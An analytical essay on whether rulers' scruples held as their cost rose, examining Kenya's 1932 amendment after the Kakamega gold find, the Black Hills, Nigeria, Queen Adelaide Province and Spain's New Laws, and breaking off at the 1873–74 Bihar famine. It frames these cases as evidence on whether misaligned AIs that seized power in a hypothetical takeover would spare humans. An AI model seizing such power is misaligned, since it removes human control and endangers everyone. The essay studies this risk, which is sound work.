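# Whether rulers' scruples survived their cost, and what that suggests about an AI that cares slightly about humans

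## What makes a ruler's restraint cheap or costly?

Empires gave fairly small groups of officials, soldiers and settlers power over large populations that could not easily resist them. Rulers mostly used that power to take land, labour and taxes. But they sometimes left a people on its land, waived a tax in a bad year, or outlawed a profitable trade, and some of them gave moral reasons for it. To help judge how far people without power can rely on the conscience of those who have it, we can ask how much these rulers gave up by holding back, and whether they kept holding back when it meant giving up more.

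The same question now comes up about artificial intelligence. A misaligned AI is one whose aims differ seriously from those its developers intended. In an AI takeover, which is so far hypothetical, misaligned AIs would gain effectively all power over the world. Some people argue that humans might survive a takeover because sparing them would take almost none of the AIs' resources. An AI would then need to care only slightly, meaning that it would be willing to spend just a tiny fraction of its resources on human survival or welfare. Doubters reply that an AI may not care even that much, or that sparing humans may not always take so little.

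### Restraint, scruple and fear

Restraint is a ruler's decision not to take from or harm subjects despite having the power to. A king who lacks the troops to seize a valley shows no restraint in leaving it alone. A scruple is a ruler's own moral reluctance, as distinct from fear of what the subjects could do. Outsiders can observe restraint, but they have to infer scruples, which are motives.

It is hard to infer a ruler's scruples from his restraint because subjects often have some power over their rulers. A government that needs people to work its mines and pay next year's taxes has a reason to keep them alive whether or not it cares about them. Subjects with votes can remove a minister, and subjects with guns can inflict losses greater than their land is worth. When a ruler holds back for these reasons, his subjects' interests count only because they coincide with his own. The test of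 a scruple is whether he would still hold back if his subjects became useless to him and lost their votes and guns. Most real cases mix scruple with self-interest, and officials' accounts of their own motives are not a reliable way to separate the two. A governor may present prudence as principle to please a pious public, or present principle as a way to save money because the treasury reads his letters.

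The scruples that restrain a ruler may be someone else's. Ministers and voters in the ruling country may hold a strong moral view that settlers in its colonies do not share. A governor who behaves well because he fears disgrace at home is acting on other people's scruples. This still counts as scruple on the ruling side, since the subjects' own power is not what makes him behave well.

### Four kinds of cost, and who bears them

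The cost of restraint is the revenue, land, security or time a ruler would have gained by taking from subjects, minus what the taking itself would have cost. Strong subjects raise the cost of taking and so lower the cost of restraint, sometimes below zero. In those cases even a ruler with no conscience will leave them alone, so restraint requires a scruple only when its cost is above zero.

Lost revenue is the simplest cost of restraint. A ruler forgoes revenue by leaving a tax uncollected, giving up a monopoly or declining to exact forced labour. The treasury loses the money, and its officials are usually close to the decision, so the people who decide feel the loss. The exception is a colony that has to fund itself, because a ministry in the home country can order a remission that costs it nothing and leaves the colonial government short of money.

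Land is different because when a ruler leaves it with its inhabitants, the main losers are the settlers and investors who would otherwise have had it. The home government formally decides who gets the land, but settlers can move in without permission, and the government must then pay for police or troops to enforce its decision. This can cost far more than just not taking the land itself.

Military risk is harder to measure, because the ruler gives up safety, and nobody can count how much is being lost at the time. A ruler who leaves a neighbouring people independent or armed may lose nothing for thirty years and then lose a province. The expected loss is the chance of the disaster multiplied by its size, and somebody has to estimate both. That is usually a commander or frontier official who would have to do the fighting and who has strong reason to make the estimates high. Ministers far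 away base their decisions on his estimates.

Asking for consent, negotiating a price or waiting for a harvest delays building a road through the fields. The delay matters little in quiet times, but in a war or a race with a rival power, losing a season may matter more than what the land is worth. The officials working to a deadline bear the consequences, though often somebody else set the deadline.

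### The cost rule

Let V be the most a ruler would give up, for its subjects' sake, to leave them alone, and let C be what it would have to give up to do so. The ruler restrains itself when V is greater than C.

Suppose a government would forgo up to £50,000 a year rather than drive a certain people from its territory. At first the land is good only for grazing, and leasing it to ranchers would bring in £10,000 a year. The government leaves the people alone, and its ministers make speeches about honour, perhaps sincerely. Then a railway connects the land to a port, and growing wheat there would bring in £200,000 a year. The government takes the land. It would still give up £50,000 a year to spare these people, but sparing them would now cost four times that. An observer who saw both decisions but didn't know about the railway would conclude that the government had become more callous.

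Restraint need not fail everywhere at once. The government may seize the plain beside the line and leave the hills, where it still gives up little by holding back.

The example assumes that whoever decides also pays. Suppose the ministers who decide would receive only a fifth of the £200,000, and the rest would go to would-be settlers. Keeping the promise then costs the ministers £40,000, which is below their limit, so they keep it. But it costs the settlers £160,000 a year, which gives them good reason to petition, bribe, or occupy the land and argue their case afterwards. So the C in the rule has to be the cost to the people who decide, including whatever the losers can do to them.

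### Does conviction really weaken as its price rises?

In *Ideology and Political/Economic Institutions*, the economic historian Douglass North (1988) wrote, "Ideology does appear to obey the law of demand." He meant that people act on a conviction less when they must give up more to do so. By ideology he meant people's perceptions of what the world is like and what it ought to be, including whether its institutions are fair. He measured its strength by how much people will give up to act on it when they could free-ride on the sacrifices of others.

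North was interested in how political institutions reduce what people sacrifice by acting on their convictions. A single vote almost never decides an election, so a voter can express a strong conviction with no more trouble than going to the polls. Voters control legislators only loosely, and lifetime tenure shields judges from interest groups. Convictions therefore shape policy more than they would if each person had to bear the full consequences of acting on his own. This helps explain why a public can vote for an expensive moral policy, such as Britain's campaign against the slave trade, when each voter bears a small share of the cost and has even less influence on the result.

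North also argued that where breaches of contract are easy to detect and punish, it makes very little difference whether people think the rules are fair, because they will comply anyway. Beliefs about fairness matter when the rules are hard to enforce. A treaty between an empire and a people with no army and no court to appeal to is close to the extreme case, and whatever makes the empire keep it has to come largely from within the empire.

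North's demand claim is thin evidence. He stated it in a few sentences of an essay about modern market economies, and the only empirical support he cited was an article by Nelson and Silberberg on shirking by legislators. The law of demand also implies only that people act on a conviction less as the sacrifice it requires grows. The decline could be gradual, or people could abandon the conviction at the first substantial sacrifice. North himself held that convictions would still be significant if everyone had to make the full sacrifice they required.

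Sociologists have a more exact version of the cost rule, the low-cost hypothesis, which Diekmann and Preisendörfer (2003) developed for environmental behaviour in *Green and Greenback*. It predicts that people's environmental concern affects their behaviour less as that behaviour gets more costly or inconvenient. Their reasoning, which is close to the cost rule, is that acting on one's principles brings some satisfaction, which may or may not make up for the extra trouble. A survey of 2,307 people drawn at random from the German population supported the prediction. Diekmann and Preisendörfer also thought it bore on the limits of attitude research in general. One weakness is their measure of cost. *Distinguishing between Low- and High-Cost Pro-Environmental Behavior* (Rau, Nicolai and colleagues, 2024) reports that they classed recycling and shopping as low-cost and travel as high-cost partly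 because that seemed plausible. Recycling and travel also differ in plenty of ways other than cost.

The hypothesis says more than that people do less of what costs more. Keuschnigg and Kratz (2018), in *Thou Shalt Recycle*, write the difference as an equation for the probability P that a household recycles, given its effort C and its environmental concern A:

log [P / (1 − P)] = β₀ + β₁C + β₂A + β₃(C × A)

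β₁ is negative if effort deters people, and β₂ is positive if concern moves them to act. If β₃, the interaction between effort and concern, is zero, the two effects add up. The low-cost hypothesis holds only if β₃ is negative, which means that concern has less effect as effort increases.

The main criticism is that this extra effect failed to appear when researchers studied a behaviour that had become easier. *The impact of attitudes and behavioral costs on environmental behavior* (Best and Kneip, 2011) surveyed people in Cologne (n = 1,882) before and after the city began collecting recycling at the kerb instead of asking residents to carry it to drop-off points. Kerbside collection raised participation strongly and concern had a moderate effect, but concern seemed to matter less once recycling was easy, the reverse of the prediction. Best and Kneip concluded that their results contradict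 the hypothesis. But the reversal was not statistically significant, and they could not rule out that effort and concern affect recycling independently, so I would call this a failure to confirm the hypothesis rather than a refutation.

Keuschnigg and Kratz partly defend the low-cost hypothesis, which holds that concern affects behaviour less as the effort required rises. Kerbside collection makes recycling so easy that people do it whatever they believe, so they studied 754 Munich residents who had to walk to a container, between a few steps and 750 metres away. The city's housing shortage makes it unlikely that anyone had picked a flat for its recycling point. The chance of always recycling fell by about 21 percentage points for plastics and 26 for glass with each extra kilometre, and rose by about 9 and 5 percentage points with each step up a five-point scale of concern. Keuschnigg and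 Kratz conclude that the hypothesis holds for plastics, which fewer than half of the residents always recycled, and fails for glass, which over 80% always recycled and which neighbours expect people to recycle. But the estimates of how the effect of concern changes with distance are very imprecise, at −7.6 for plastics (standard error 16.2) and 11.2 for glass (standard error 11.6). They rely instead on plotted effects at each distance, because the interaction in this kind of model is hard to read from one coefficient.

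So the recycling studies support the claim that cost and conviction both affect conduct much better than the claim that conviction matters less as cost rises. The cost rule needs only the first claim. The studies also involve short walks with a bag of bottles, so they are no basis for predicting how a cabinet will behave when a province is at stake.

### The test by changed cost

Comparing rulers across empires reveals little about how the sacrifice a promise requires affects whether they keep it. A ruler who kept a promise that required a large sacrifice and another who broke one that required little may have differed in conscience, or ruled peoples of very different strength. A better comparison follows the same rulers, bound by the same promise, before and after a change in how much they had to give up to keep it. If their scruples and their subjects' power stayed roughly the same, a change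 in conduct suggests that the size of the sacrifice mattered. Best and Kneip's study uses this design, but it examines a city's residents rather than a government.

Such a case also gives upper and lower bounds on how much the ruler cared. In the railway example, the kept and broken promises show that the government valued its subjects' interest at between £10,000 and £200,000 a year. Restraint that requires no sacrifice gives almost no information, because a ruler who cares deeply, one who cares slightly and one who has found no use for the land will all leave it alone. It therefore helps to find evidence that the ruler gave something up even in the years when restraint required little, for example by turning away a buyer or keeping a garrison on the boundary.

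Historians have to measure the cost of a ruler's restraint separately from whether the restraint lasted. Rau and colleagues classed green habits as high-cost when few of the people they surveyed practised them or meant to, which may be a sensible way to plan a campaign. If historians classed rulers' promises by how often they were kept, the rule that costly promises get broken would be true by definition. They can avoid this by using prices, tax returns and military estimates from before the decision. The change in cost should also have an outside cause, such as a mineral find or a foreign war, since a ruler who builds a railway to open the land has already made the decision.

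Comparing how the same rulers acted before and after land rose in value assumes that their scruples stayed fixed, which may not be true. Ministers leave office, so "the same rulers" often means only the same government under new people. Those who stay may also come to believe, once the land is valuable, that its owners never used it properly or that the promise never covered it. The record of decisions alone doesn't show whether the rise in value changed a ruler's convictions in this way or whether he still thought the taking wrong and did it anyway, though private letters sometimes do. Treaties over land still suit this comparison fairly well, because a treaty records what the ruler promised and the value of land can change within a few years of the signing.

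## Did promises to leave subjects their land survive gold and settlers?

Kenya in the early 1930s comes close to the comparison described above. In less than three years, the British government made a written promise about land, a settler found gold on that land, and the government rewrote the promise. Two of the men who had argued hardest for such a promise were in the cabinet that changed it.

### Kenya's reserves and the Kakamega gold

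About 17,000 Europeans and nearly three million Africans lived in Kenya at the time. The colonial government had marked out reserves for the African tribes but had a poor record of respecting them. In 1905 an official committee declared that a reserve should be "absolutely inviolable" once the government had established it. A few years later the government broke its treaty with the Masai and moved them elsewhere, as one member reminded the House of Commons (Hansard, 1933).

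Two commissions from London then pressed for secure boundaries. The second, under Sir Edward Hilton Young, reported in 1928 that the government should accept "economic loss to the community" rather than weaken Africans' confidence in its good faith. That year Kenya's governor introduced a bill to set the reserves aside permanently. It let him take land out of a reserve for mining, and if he took more than 200 acres he could choose whether to add other land in return. Labour came to power in Britain in 1929, and its Colonial Secretary, Lord Passfield, insisted that adding land be compulsory in those cases. His deputy told the Commons in January 1930 that money would not be an alternative to land, according to Hansard (1930). Kenya's Legislative Council objected, but Passfield held firm and the Native Lands Trust Ordinance became law in May 1930. A month later the British government declared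 that any departure from it would be "a flagrant breach of trust".

In October 1931 Louis Johnson, an American farmer, arrived in the town of Eldoret with gold he had found at Kakamega, inside the North Kavirondo reserve, the home of the Luyia people. The world slump had bankrupted many settler farmers, and they flocked to the field to earn a living, according to Old Africa's *The Kakamega Goldfields*. Locusts and drought had made the settlers' position worse, and the colony had a large budget deficit. About 400 prospectors had arrived by the end of the year.

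Kenya's legislature amended the ordinance in December 1932, with London's approval. The original had been law for thirty-one months, and prospectors had established fourteen months earlier that there was gold. The amendment covered land that the governor took out of a reserve "temporarily" for a mining lease.

| | Ordinance of May 1930 | Amendment of December 1932 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Land in exchange | The governor must add land equal in extent and, as far as possible, in value | The governor need not add any land while the lease or its renewals last |
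| Money | Covers buildings, crops, disturbance and any difference in value | Replaces land as the compensation |
| Consultation | The central lands board must bring the proposal to the local native council | The board need not tell the council or the people concerned, though a local board with African members still considers each case |
| End of the lease | No provision, since the exchange is permanent | The land returns to the reserve |

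A mining lease could run for 21 or 42 years, and the government could renew it. A farmer who lost his fields to a "temporary" lease might therefore never get them back, and even if his grandchildren did, decades of pits and trenches might have left the land unfit for planting.

### The debate in London

Opposition members challenged the change while it was still before Kenya's legislature. One said that Africans regarded the ordinance as their Magna Carta. The new Colonial Secretary, Sir Philip Cunliffe-Lister, answered that the gold belonged to the Crown and said, "It is going to be worked" (Hansard, 1932). He thought holding up the goldfield on "a technical point" would be a dereliction of duty, and he expected Africans to gain most from it through wages and a market for their crops.

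Both Houses debated the matter on 8 February 1933. Hansard's *Native Rights in Kenya* records the Lords debate, in which Passfield himself, the Archbishop of Canterbury and Lord Lugard, a former governor of Nigeria, attacked the government. Lugard accepted that miners would work the gold, but asked why the government had to break its pledge to replace land it took with other land to let them. Passfield argued that the government had reserved the land for tribes, including generations not yet born, so even full compensation to every displaced family would leave the promise broken. He also recalled a 1930 pledge never to expropriate Africans for anyone's private profit.

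Lord Hailsham replied for the government. The governor had not yet granted any leases and expected to grant at most ten, of 100 acres each. These would cover about one and a half square miles and affect fewer than 300 of the reserve's roughly 346,000 people. The nearest spare land was probably 50 miles away, and Hailsham said that a family offered a plot there would think the government was mocking it. The governor would instead find room for displaced families among their neighbours. The Archbishop objected that Luyia custom allowed a family to eject strangers from its land, so the newcomers would have no security. Hailsham answered that the government would back them.

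Hailsham, arguing for the government, thought the native council would very likely oppose every mining lease, and he saw no purpose in asking its opinion "without any intention of taking it". He called the arrangement an interim measure until a land commission under Sir Morris Carter reported. In the Commons, Labour moved that any African who lost reserved land should receive an equal area outside the reserves, and that all mineral profits should benefit the African population. The House rejected the motion by 208 to 57 and approved the government's action as "both equitable and expedient".

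### What keeping the promise would have cost

The government could have kept its promise without giving up the gold, because the 1930 ordinance already allowed mining. Keeping it would have meant finding land to exchange and taking the time to consult the council. On Hailsham's figures, the exchange came to 1,000 acres in a colony of 225,000 square miles, where, Passfield said, many settlers would gladly have given up their farms for a passage home. If ministers believed those figures, they broke a solemn pledge even though keeping it would have required little.

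Ministers may have expected the goldfield to grow. The government's geologist, Sir Albert Kitson, put its area at 5,900 square miles and recommended opening 1,485 of them to general prospecting, and Hailsham admitted that prospecting would probably spread before the Carter commission reported. Giving land for land could then have become expensive. But in that case Parliament was approving the amendment based on an estimate that ministers had reason to think was too low. Whether or not they expected the field to grow, the government valued its word much less than its language of 1930 had implied.

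Ministers were probably more concerned about delay than about the amount of land involved. Hailsham said the amendment's whole purpose was to stop mining from being held up until the commission reported. Yet the colonial treasury's direct share of the gold was small. A Labour member told the Commons that two women had taken about £17,500 of gold in three weeks, of which the government received £850. Prospectors and settlers had far more to lose from a delay than the treasury did, so it matters how much influence they had.

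The settlers had been unable to stop Passfield from overriding the Legislative Council in 1930. After the gold find they remained conciliatory in public. Their political leader said that he wanted Africans to have a fair deal, and the *Times* correspondent reported that most people in the colony would welcome a delay. But Passfield had heard in private that the reserves had settled the division of land between black and white once and for all, and that everything outside them was virtually promised to the whites. On that view, any addition to a reserve would come out of land that settlers expected to have. If ministers feared the settlers' anger, that fits the cost rule, but this account of the settlers' motives comes from one opponent.

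A change of government is a more serious rival explanation. The Labour government fell in August 1931, two months before Johnson's find, and the National Government that followed was mainly Conservative. Labour had added the duty to give land for land, so its successors may have felt less bound by it. Even so, Passfield could not remember a single witness objecting to the pledge before the parliamentary committee that examined East Africa in 1930 and 1931. Ramsay MacDonald was prime minister both when the ordinance passed and when it was amended. Hilton Young and William Ormsby-Gore, who had led the two commissions that pressed for secure reserves, were both in the cabinet that approved the amendment, and Hailsham cited them in its defence. The change of party may explain why ministers gave up this clause so easily, but not why they amended the ordinance at all, and Labour in opposition also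 wanted the gold mined.

Racial doctrine explains less, because it hardly changed in those thirty-one months. The Archbishop called the Luyia "childlike" while defending their land. Such attitudes made it easier for ministers to leave the council out, but they were just as common when Passfield included it.

The Luyia themselves had few ways to punish the government for breaking its promise. Hansard (1933) records that seventeen men from the reserve petitioned the Commons in May 1933. They said that money could not fully compensate them for land, and asked that the government do the prospecting instead of a crowd of individuals. The historian Priscilla Shilaro (2000), in *A failed Eldorado*, concludes that the imperial and colonial governments "flagrantly violated Luyia land rights on account of economic imperatives", and that Luyia distrust of official farming schemes outlasted colonial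 rule. By 1952 the goldfield had failed, having given most Luyia households very little. Ministers had acted on a forecast of wealth, and keeping the promise would have cost much less than they expected.

### The Black Hills

The United States promised the Sioux their land after failing to beat them. Teaching American History's *Fort Laramie Treaty* describes how the Sioux and their allies fought Red Cloud's War of 1866–68 to close the Bozeman Trail, a route lined with army forts that crossed their country to the Montana goldfields. In the treaty of April 1868, the government agreed to abandon the forts and set apart a Great Sioux Reservation, including the Black Hills in present-day South Dakota, for the Sioux's "absolute and undisturbed use and occupation". Any later sale of reservation land would need the signatures of three-quarters of the adult men, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's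 *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians* (1980). Fear of another war is enough to explain this promise, even if the negotiators also had scruples.

In 1874 Lieutenant Colonel George Custer led an army expedition into the hills and reported gold. The country was in a depression, and prospectors set out at once. For about a year the army tried to keep them out, sometimes by force. This is the best evidence that the government put some value on its promise, because it was using soldiers against its own citizens to protect land that many voters wanted. But it also had reason to avoid provoking the Sioux. In 1875 government commissioners offered $6 million for the hills, but Sioux leaders asked for far more and the talks collapsed.

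That November President Ulysses Grant confidentially decided that the army should stop resisting the miners. In a letter the U.S. Supreme Court quotes, General Philip Sheridan passed on Grant's reasoning that resistance only made the miners keener. War followed in 1876. The Sioux and their allies destroyed Custer's force at the Little Bighorn in June, but the army wore them down over the following months. Many Sioux had come to depend on government rations, and Congress cut these off until they gave up the hills. Only about a tenth of the adult men signed the commissioners' agreement. Congress enacted it anyway in February 1877, nearly nine years after the treaty and less than three after Custer's report.

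Grant was president from 1869 to 1877, so the same administration first enforced the treaty and then abandoned it. Contempt for the Sioux was widespread throughout his presidency. Before gold was found in the Black Hills in 1874, frontier newspapers and politicians had called for the hills to be opened, without success. The gold drew thousands of prospectors, who didn't need to lobby because they could walk in and force the government to either police them for years or give way.

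The decline of Sioux power is harder to exclude as an explanation. Hunters were destroying the buffalo herds, and the new transcontinental railway had made the Bozeman Trail less important and the army easier to supply. Taking the Black Hills was probably less dangerous in 1877 than it would have been in 1868, and leaving them alone now meant forgoing gold. A government with no scruples might have made and broken the treaty at about the same times. The discovery was also not wholly an outside event, since the government had sent the expedition that found the gold. Kenya is a better test in both respects, because the Luyia had no army whose decline could explain the change, and witnesses had told Parliament's committee that important mineral finds there were unlikely.

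In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled, by eight votes to one, that Congress had taken the Black Hills without fair payment. It upheld an award of $17.1 million plus interest from 1877, for a total of over $100 million. The Sioux have refused the money and still do not own the land. The sum had grown to more than $2 billion by the time Jace Weaver introduced extracts from the ruling in *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians*. In a smaller dispute, the seventeen petitioners from North Kavirondo had also argued that cash was no substitute for the land itself.

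### Nigeria, where peasants already paid

British officials in West Africa left African farmland alone for decades, despite pressure from William Lever, a very rich soap manufacturer and later Lord Leverhulme. Lever wanted large, secure tracts of palm forest to supply his factories, but the Colonial Office turned down his proposals for Nigeria from 1907 onwards. In 1911 he went to the Belgian Congo, whose government let him choose up to 750,000 hectares. When he tried Nigeria again in the 1920s, the governor, Sir Hugh Clifford, argued publicly against plantations. In northern Nigeria, a 1910 law placed the land under the governor's control for the benefit of its inhabitants, and outsiders could not acquire a valid title without his consent.

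Clifford's case was largely economic. He argued that peasants who worked their own trees produced cheaply and looked after themselves, whereas a plantation needed capital and a large hired workforce that the government might have to help recruit. Nigerian farmers were already exporting palm oil, palm kernels and cocoa in bulk, and groundnut exports from the north grew quickly once the railway reached Kano. The government collected its revenue from this trade without moving anybody, so refusing Lever cost it little, and possibly nothing.

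The policy outlasted several changes of party in London. Kenya's policy failed in the same decades and under much the same ideas about race, so neither the party in power nor the racial ideas of the time can explain why the two colonies differed. The presence of settlers explains at least part of the difference. Nigeria had almost none, and the British merchants who bought from peasants did not want Lever to bypass them. African resistance also mattered. Chiefs and Lagos lawyers fought land measures at home and in London, and in 1921 they won a case before the Privy Council, the empire's highest court, which confirmed that a community was entitled to compensation for its land.

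Restraint that required so little sacrifice reveals little about conscience, but two neighbouring cases give some idea of its limits. On the Jos plateau in northern Nigeria, which had tin, the government granted mining leases over land that people were farming, despite its protective land law. Lugard cited the tinfield as a warning in the Kenya debate, since people had expected it to be short-lived but it had gone on for some twenty-five years. In the British Cameroons, which Britain took from Germany and governed together with Nigeria, German planters had already seized land and built estates. Officials considered returning the land to its former owners, but decided the estates were too valuable to break up and auctioned them in 1924, mostly to the German firms that had held them before.

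Officials in Nigeria, however, kept refusing to turn peasant land over to large estates. Lever and others warned in the 1920s that plantations in the Congo and Sumatra would undersell Nigerian palm oil, and Sumatra did overtake Nigeria in the following decade. Either the officials cared enough to accept a modest loss, or they doubted the warnings and feared that plantations might cause unrest.

### Queen Adelaide Province, returned and annexed again

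Lord Glenelg's decision to give land back to the Xhosa was to a fair extent a victory for conscience, as it is often described. In May 1835, during a war on the Cape Colony's eastern frontier, the governor, Sir Benjamin D'Urban, annexed the country between the Keiskamma and Kei rivers and named it Queen Adelaide Province. He meant to drive the Xhosa across the Kei, but his troops could not do it, and that September he agreed to let them stay as British subjects. Glenelg, the Colonial Secretary, was a devout evangelical who had been listening to missionaries and anti-slavery campaigners. In December he wrote to D'Urban that the colony's past treatment of the Xhosa had given them ample justification for war, and that Britain had no right to the land. By the end of 1836 the colony had given up the land and signed treaties with the chiefs.

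Colonial secretaries did not normally tell a governor in writing that the enemy had been in the right, and Glenelg took a good deal of abuse from settlers for doing so. But keeping the province would have required a large garrison among people Britain had failed to defeat, and the Treasury disliked paying for frontier wars. On balance, restraint cost London little and may have saved it money. The settlers who wanted the land for sheep bore most of the loss, and they had no vote in Britain.

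Restraint lasted eleven years. After another war, in 1846–47, Sir Harry Smith annexed the same country as British Kaffraria. He had administered it under D'Urban and was now back as governor. He left much of it to the Xhosa but put them under British magistrates and broke the chiefs' authority. He also added a strip further west to the Cape and opened parts of that strip to settlers and to the Mfengu, African allies of the colony. The Xhosa fought again from 1850 to 1853, and the government confiscated more land. In 1856–57 many Xhosa killed their cattle to obey a prophecy. Tens of thousands starved, and the governor brought European settlers into the emptied districts.

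Price alone does not explain this reversal well. Wool had made the pasture more valuable, but ruling the Xhosa against their will was still expensive, as the war of 1850 soon showed. The official estimate of that expense had fallen, however, because Smith assured London that he could hold the territory with few troops. The politics had also changed. Glenelg had left office in 1839, the colony had abandoned his treaty system, and the humanitarians in Parliament had lost influence. Settler newspapers had spent a decade describing the Xhosa as incorrigible thieves, and the war of 1846 persuaded many people in Britain to agree. Hardening racial opinion explains little in Kenya, but it is a likely cause here, as is the change of minister. Xhosa resistance made the province too expensive to keep in 1836, but it also gave Smith his reason for taking it back in 1847.

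## Did rulers protect subjects when it cost them revenue?

When governments broke promises about land, most of the gain went to settlers and miners. Lost revenue comes out of the ruler's own treasury, so it tests a ruler's scruples more directly. Spanish officials in the 1540s and officials in British India from the 1870s wrote that their subjects' lives mattered more than money. Each government later had to decide how much money it would give up to protect those lives.

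### The encomienda and the New Laws

Spanish conquistadors in the Americas expected a reward, but the Crown had little cash, so it gave many of them an encomienda, a grant of the labour and tribute of a particular group of Indians. The Indians remained legally free, and the holder, called an encomendero, was supposed to protect them and have them taught Christianity, but many encomenderos worked them like slaves. Grants could lapse, so encomenderos badly wanted the right to leave them to their children. Spaniards also owned other Indians as slaves, mainly war captives and people bought from Indian owners.

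Bartolomé de las Casas had been an encomendero in the Caribbean before he gave up his Indians and became a Dominican friar. In 1540 he returned to Spain to lobby Charles V, the emperor and king of Spain. He described massacres and deadly forced labour to the court, and asked Charles to abolish both slavery and the encomienda. Charles issued the New Laws in November 1542 and added to them the next year.

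The Internet Modern History Sourcebook's English text of *The New Laws of the Indies, 1542* forbids any further enslavement of Indians for any reason, even rebellion. Courts had to free existing slaves unless the owner could prove a legitimate title. Royal officials, bishops and monasteries had to surrender their encomiendas at once, and private holders with an excessive number of Indians had to give some up. The most controversial clause banned new encomiendas and ended inheritance. When a holder died, his Indians would pass to the Crown, which might grant his widow and children a pension out of the tribute.

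Another clause ordered local officials to close the pearl fisheries of Venezuela, where many Indian and African divers had died, if they could not prevent further deaths. Charles valued the divers' lives "much more highly (as is right)" than his profit from pearls. But the oldest and richest oyster beds had nearly run out by 1542, and pearl fishing continued elsewhere, increasingly with enslaved Africans.

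Historians disagree about how far conscience moved Charles. Many give Las Casas almost all the credit for the New Laws. Others think Charles used his campaign as a pretext to break the encomenderos before they became a feudal nobility. Masters (2022), in *¿Por qué se decretaron las Leyes Nuevas de 1542?*, argues from documents in the Escorial library that both accounts need correcting. In 1541 ministers of the Council of Castile warned Charles that Peruvian conquistadors were infiltrating the Council of the Indies, which governed the colonies. The conquistadors' agents had tried to marry into councillors' families and to bribe councillors with gifts to their wives. Las Casas probably became important only in the spring of 1542, after this scandal had made Charles willing to consider wider reforms. García Añoveros, in *Carlos V y la abolición de la esclavitud de los indios*, gives conscience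 a larger part. He holds that Charles banned the enslavement of Indians on the basis of arguments by Spain's best theologians and jurists, who unanimously condemned the practice.

Financial interest and scruple could both have been at work, in different clauses. Ending the inheritance of encomiendas would have made the Crown richer, because it would have collected the tribute from each encomendero's Indians after he died, so a king without scruples might have done it too. The slavery ban is better evidence of a scruple, because the Crown had been taking a share of the value of Indians enslaved in war and stood to lose that revenue.

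### The revolt in Peru

Blasco Núñez Vela, the first viceroy of Peru, arrived in 1544 and insisted on enforcing the New Laws to the letter. The encomenderos turned to Gonzalo Pizarro, a half-brother of the man who had conquered the Incas, to lead them. The judges sent to govern with the viceroy arrested him and put him on a ship, and Pizarro entered Lima with an army and took over the government. Núñez Vela escaped and raised troops in the north, but Pizarro's army defeated and killed him near Quito in January 1546.

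Charles had given way three months earlier, so the viceroy's death cannot have been his reason. On 20 October 1545, he revoked the clause that ended inheritance and let encomenderos pass their grants on for one more generation. Peru was already in danger of rebellion, and colonists in Mexico had protested too. Franciscan and Dominican friars in Mexico had petitioned for permanent encomiendas because they feared that Spaniards would otherwise abandon the country. According to the encyclopedia entry *New Laws of 1542*, Mexico's viceroy, Antonio de Mendoza, avoided a revolt by not enforcing the disputed clauses.

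As long as the encomenderos obeyed, the king could expect this clause to bring him more tribute. Once they rebelled, keeping it meant fighting for Peru on the far side of the world and perhaps losing the country's gold and silver, while Charles was deep in debt from his European wars. He dropped it within three years of issuing it. The priest Pedro de la Gasca then went to Peru with the revocation and an offer of pardons. Many of Pizarro's followers deserted, and La Gasca had Pizarro beheaded in April 1548.

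Charles left the clause revoked after winning, which suggests that fear was not his only reason for giving way. La Gasca even gave new encomiendas to men who had come over to the king's side. In the 1550s Peru's encomenderos offered Charles's son, Philip II, several million ducats to make their grants permanent. Philip was close to bankruptcy and wanted to accept. Las Casas and a group of Peruvian Indian lords promised to beat the encomenderos' offer by 100,000 ducats, the Council of the Indies objected to a sale, and Philip never completed it. The councillors had a selfish reason to object, since hereditary lords an ocean away would have been hard to control. Still, both bidders now assumed that the king would want money to protect the Indians from permanent encomiendas.

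### How well did the ban on slavery hold?

The ban on enslaving Indians stayed in law, but how well it worked depended heavily on who was in charge locally. Two very different men ran Central America in succession.

Alonso Maldonado treated Indians considerately before his family's fortune depended on encomiendas, and much less so afterwards. As a judge in Guatemala in the 1530s, he lowered the Indians' tribute and made a secret agreement with Las Casas to keep Spaniards out of a district that the friars hoped to convert peacefully. Around 1544 he married the only child of Francisco de Montejo, the conquistador who governed Yucatán and Chiapas. He became the first president of the high court that the New Laws created for the region, but he barely enforced those laws. Las Casas and another bishop accused him of living, with his relatives and servants, off the labour and tribute of more than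 60,000 Indians. Both bishops had quarrelled with Maldonado, but an encomendero made similar charges.

His successor, Alonso López Cerrato, took over in 1548 and freed large numbers of Indian slaves, often without giving their owners a hearing. One of his judges, who wanted the credit himself, later claimed a total of more than 5,000. A Franciscan complained that Cerrato had freed the slaves with hammer blows, whereas Mendoza in Mexico had used a muffled file. The bishop of Guatemala protested that no Indian would now look after the cattle. The Crown replied in 1550 that it was amazed he disapproved of freeing slaves. It kept the ban despite the settlers' complaints, but most of the loss fell on the settlers rather than the treasury.

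The Crown was less firm about its ban on enslaving Indians when the ban hindered a war. The Lacandon of the Chiapas forests had been raiding Christian Indian villages and had killed two friars. In 1556 the Council of the Indies favoured suspending the ban there, because it thought encomenderos would join an expedition only if they could keep the captives. The king gave ambiguous consent, and in 1559 the expedition brought about 150 Lacandon back to Guatemala as slaves. Half a century later another king allowed soldiers in southern Chile to enslave Indians who resisted Spanish rule, and the practice continued for decades.

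Two differences may explain why the ban on slavery lasted so much longer than the ban on inheriting encomiendas. The theologians' case against slavery was stronger, since many friars who condemned slavery were willing to accept the encomienda. The ban on slavery also took less from the most dangerous colonists. Peru's great encomenderos drew their wealth from tribute and labour that they could claim without owning anyone, and rich Spaniards could buy Africans instead. The historian Verlinden describes how Hernán Cortés, the conqueror of Mexico, contracted for enslaved Africans in 1542, shortly before Charles issued the New Laws. He thinks Cortés was well informed about what was coming. Nobody can tell from the outcome whether the stronger moral objection or the smaller loss to colonists mattered more.

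Forced labour also continued under other names, and the king's scruples were weakest where his revenue was greatest. In the 1570s Francisco de Toledo, the viceroy of Peru, made Indian communities send more than 13,000 men a year to the silver mines at Potosí for low wages. The king was entitled to a fifth of the silver. The men were legally free, so the slavery ban did not apply, but many died of the work.

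### Rice for Bihar, 1873–74

A government can avoid enslaving people by doing nothing, but to keep them alive through a famine it must buy food, transport it and find staff to distribute it. A ruler might sincerely think it wrong to harm his subjects and still deny that he has to feed them. His failure to feed them is therefore weaker evidence of callousness than seizing their land would be. But the British government of India collected land tax from peasants in good years, so it had more responsibility for them in a famine than a bystander would have had.

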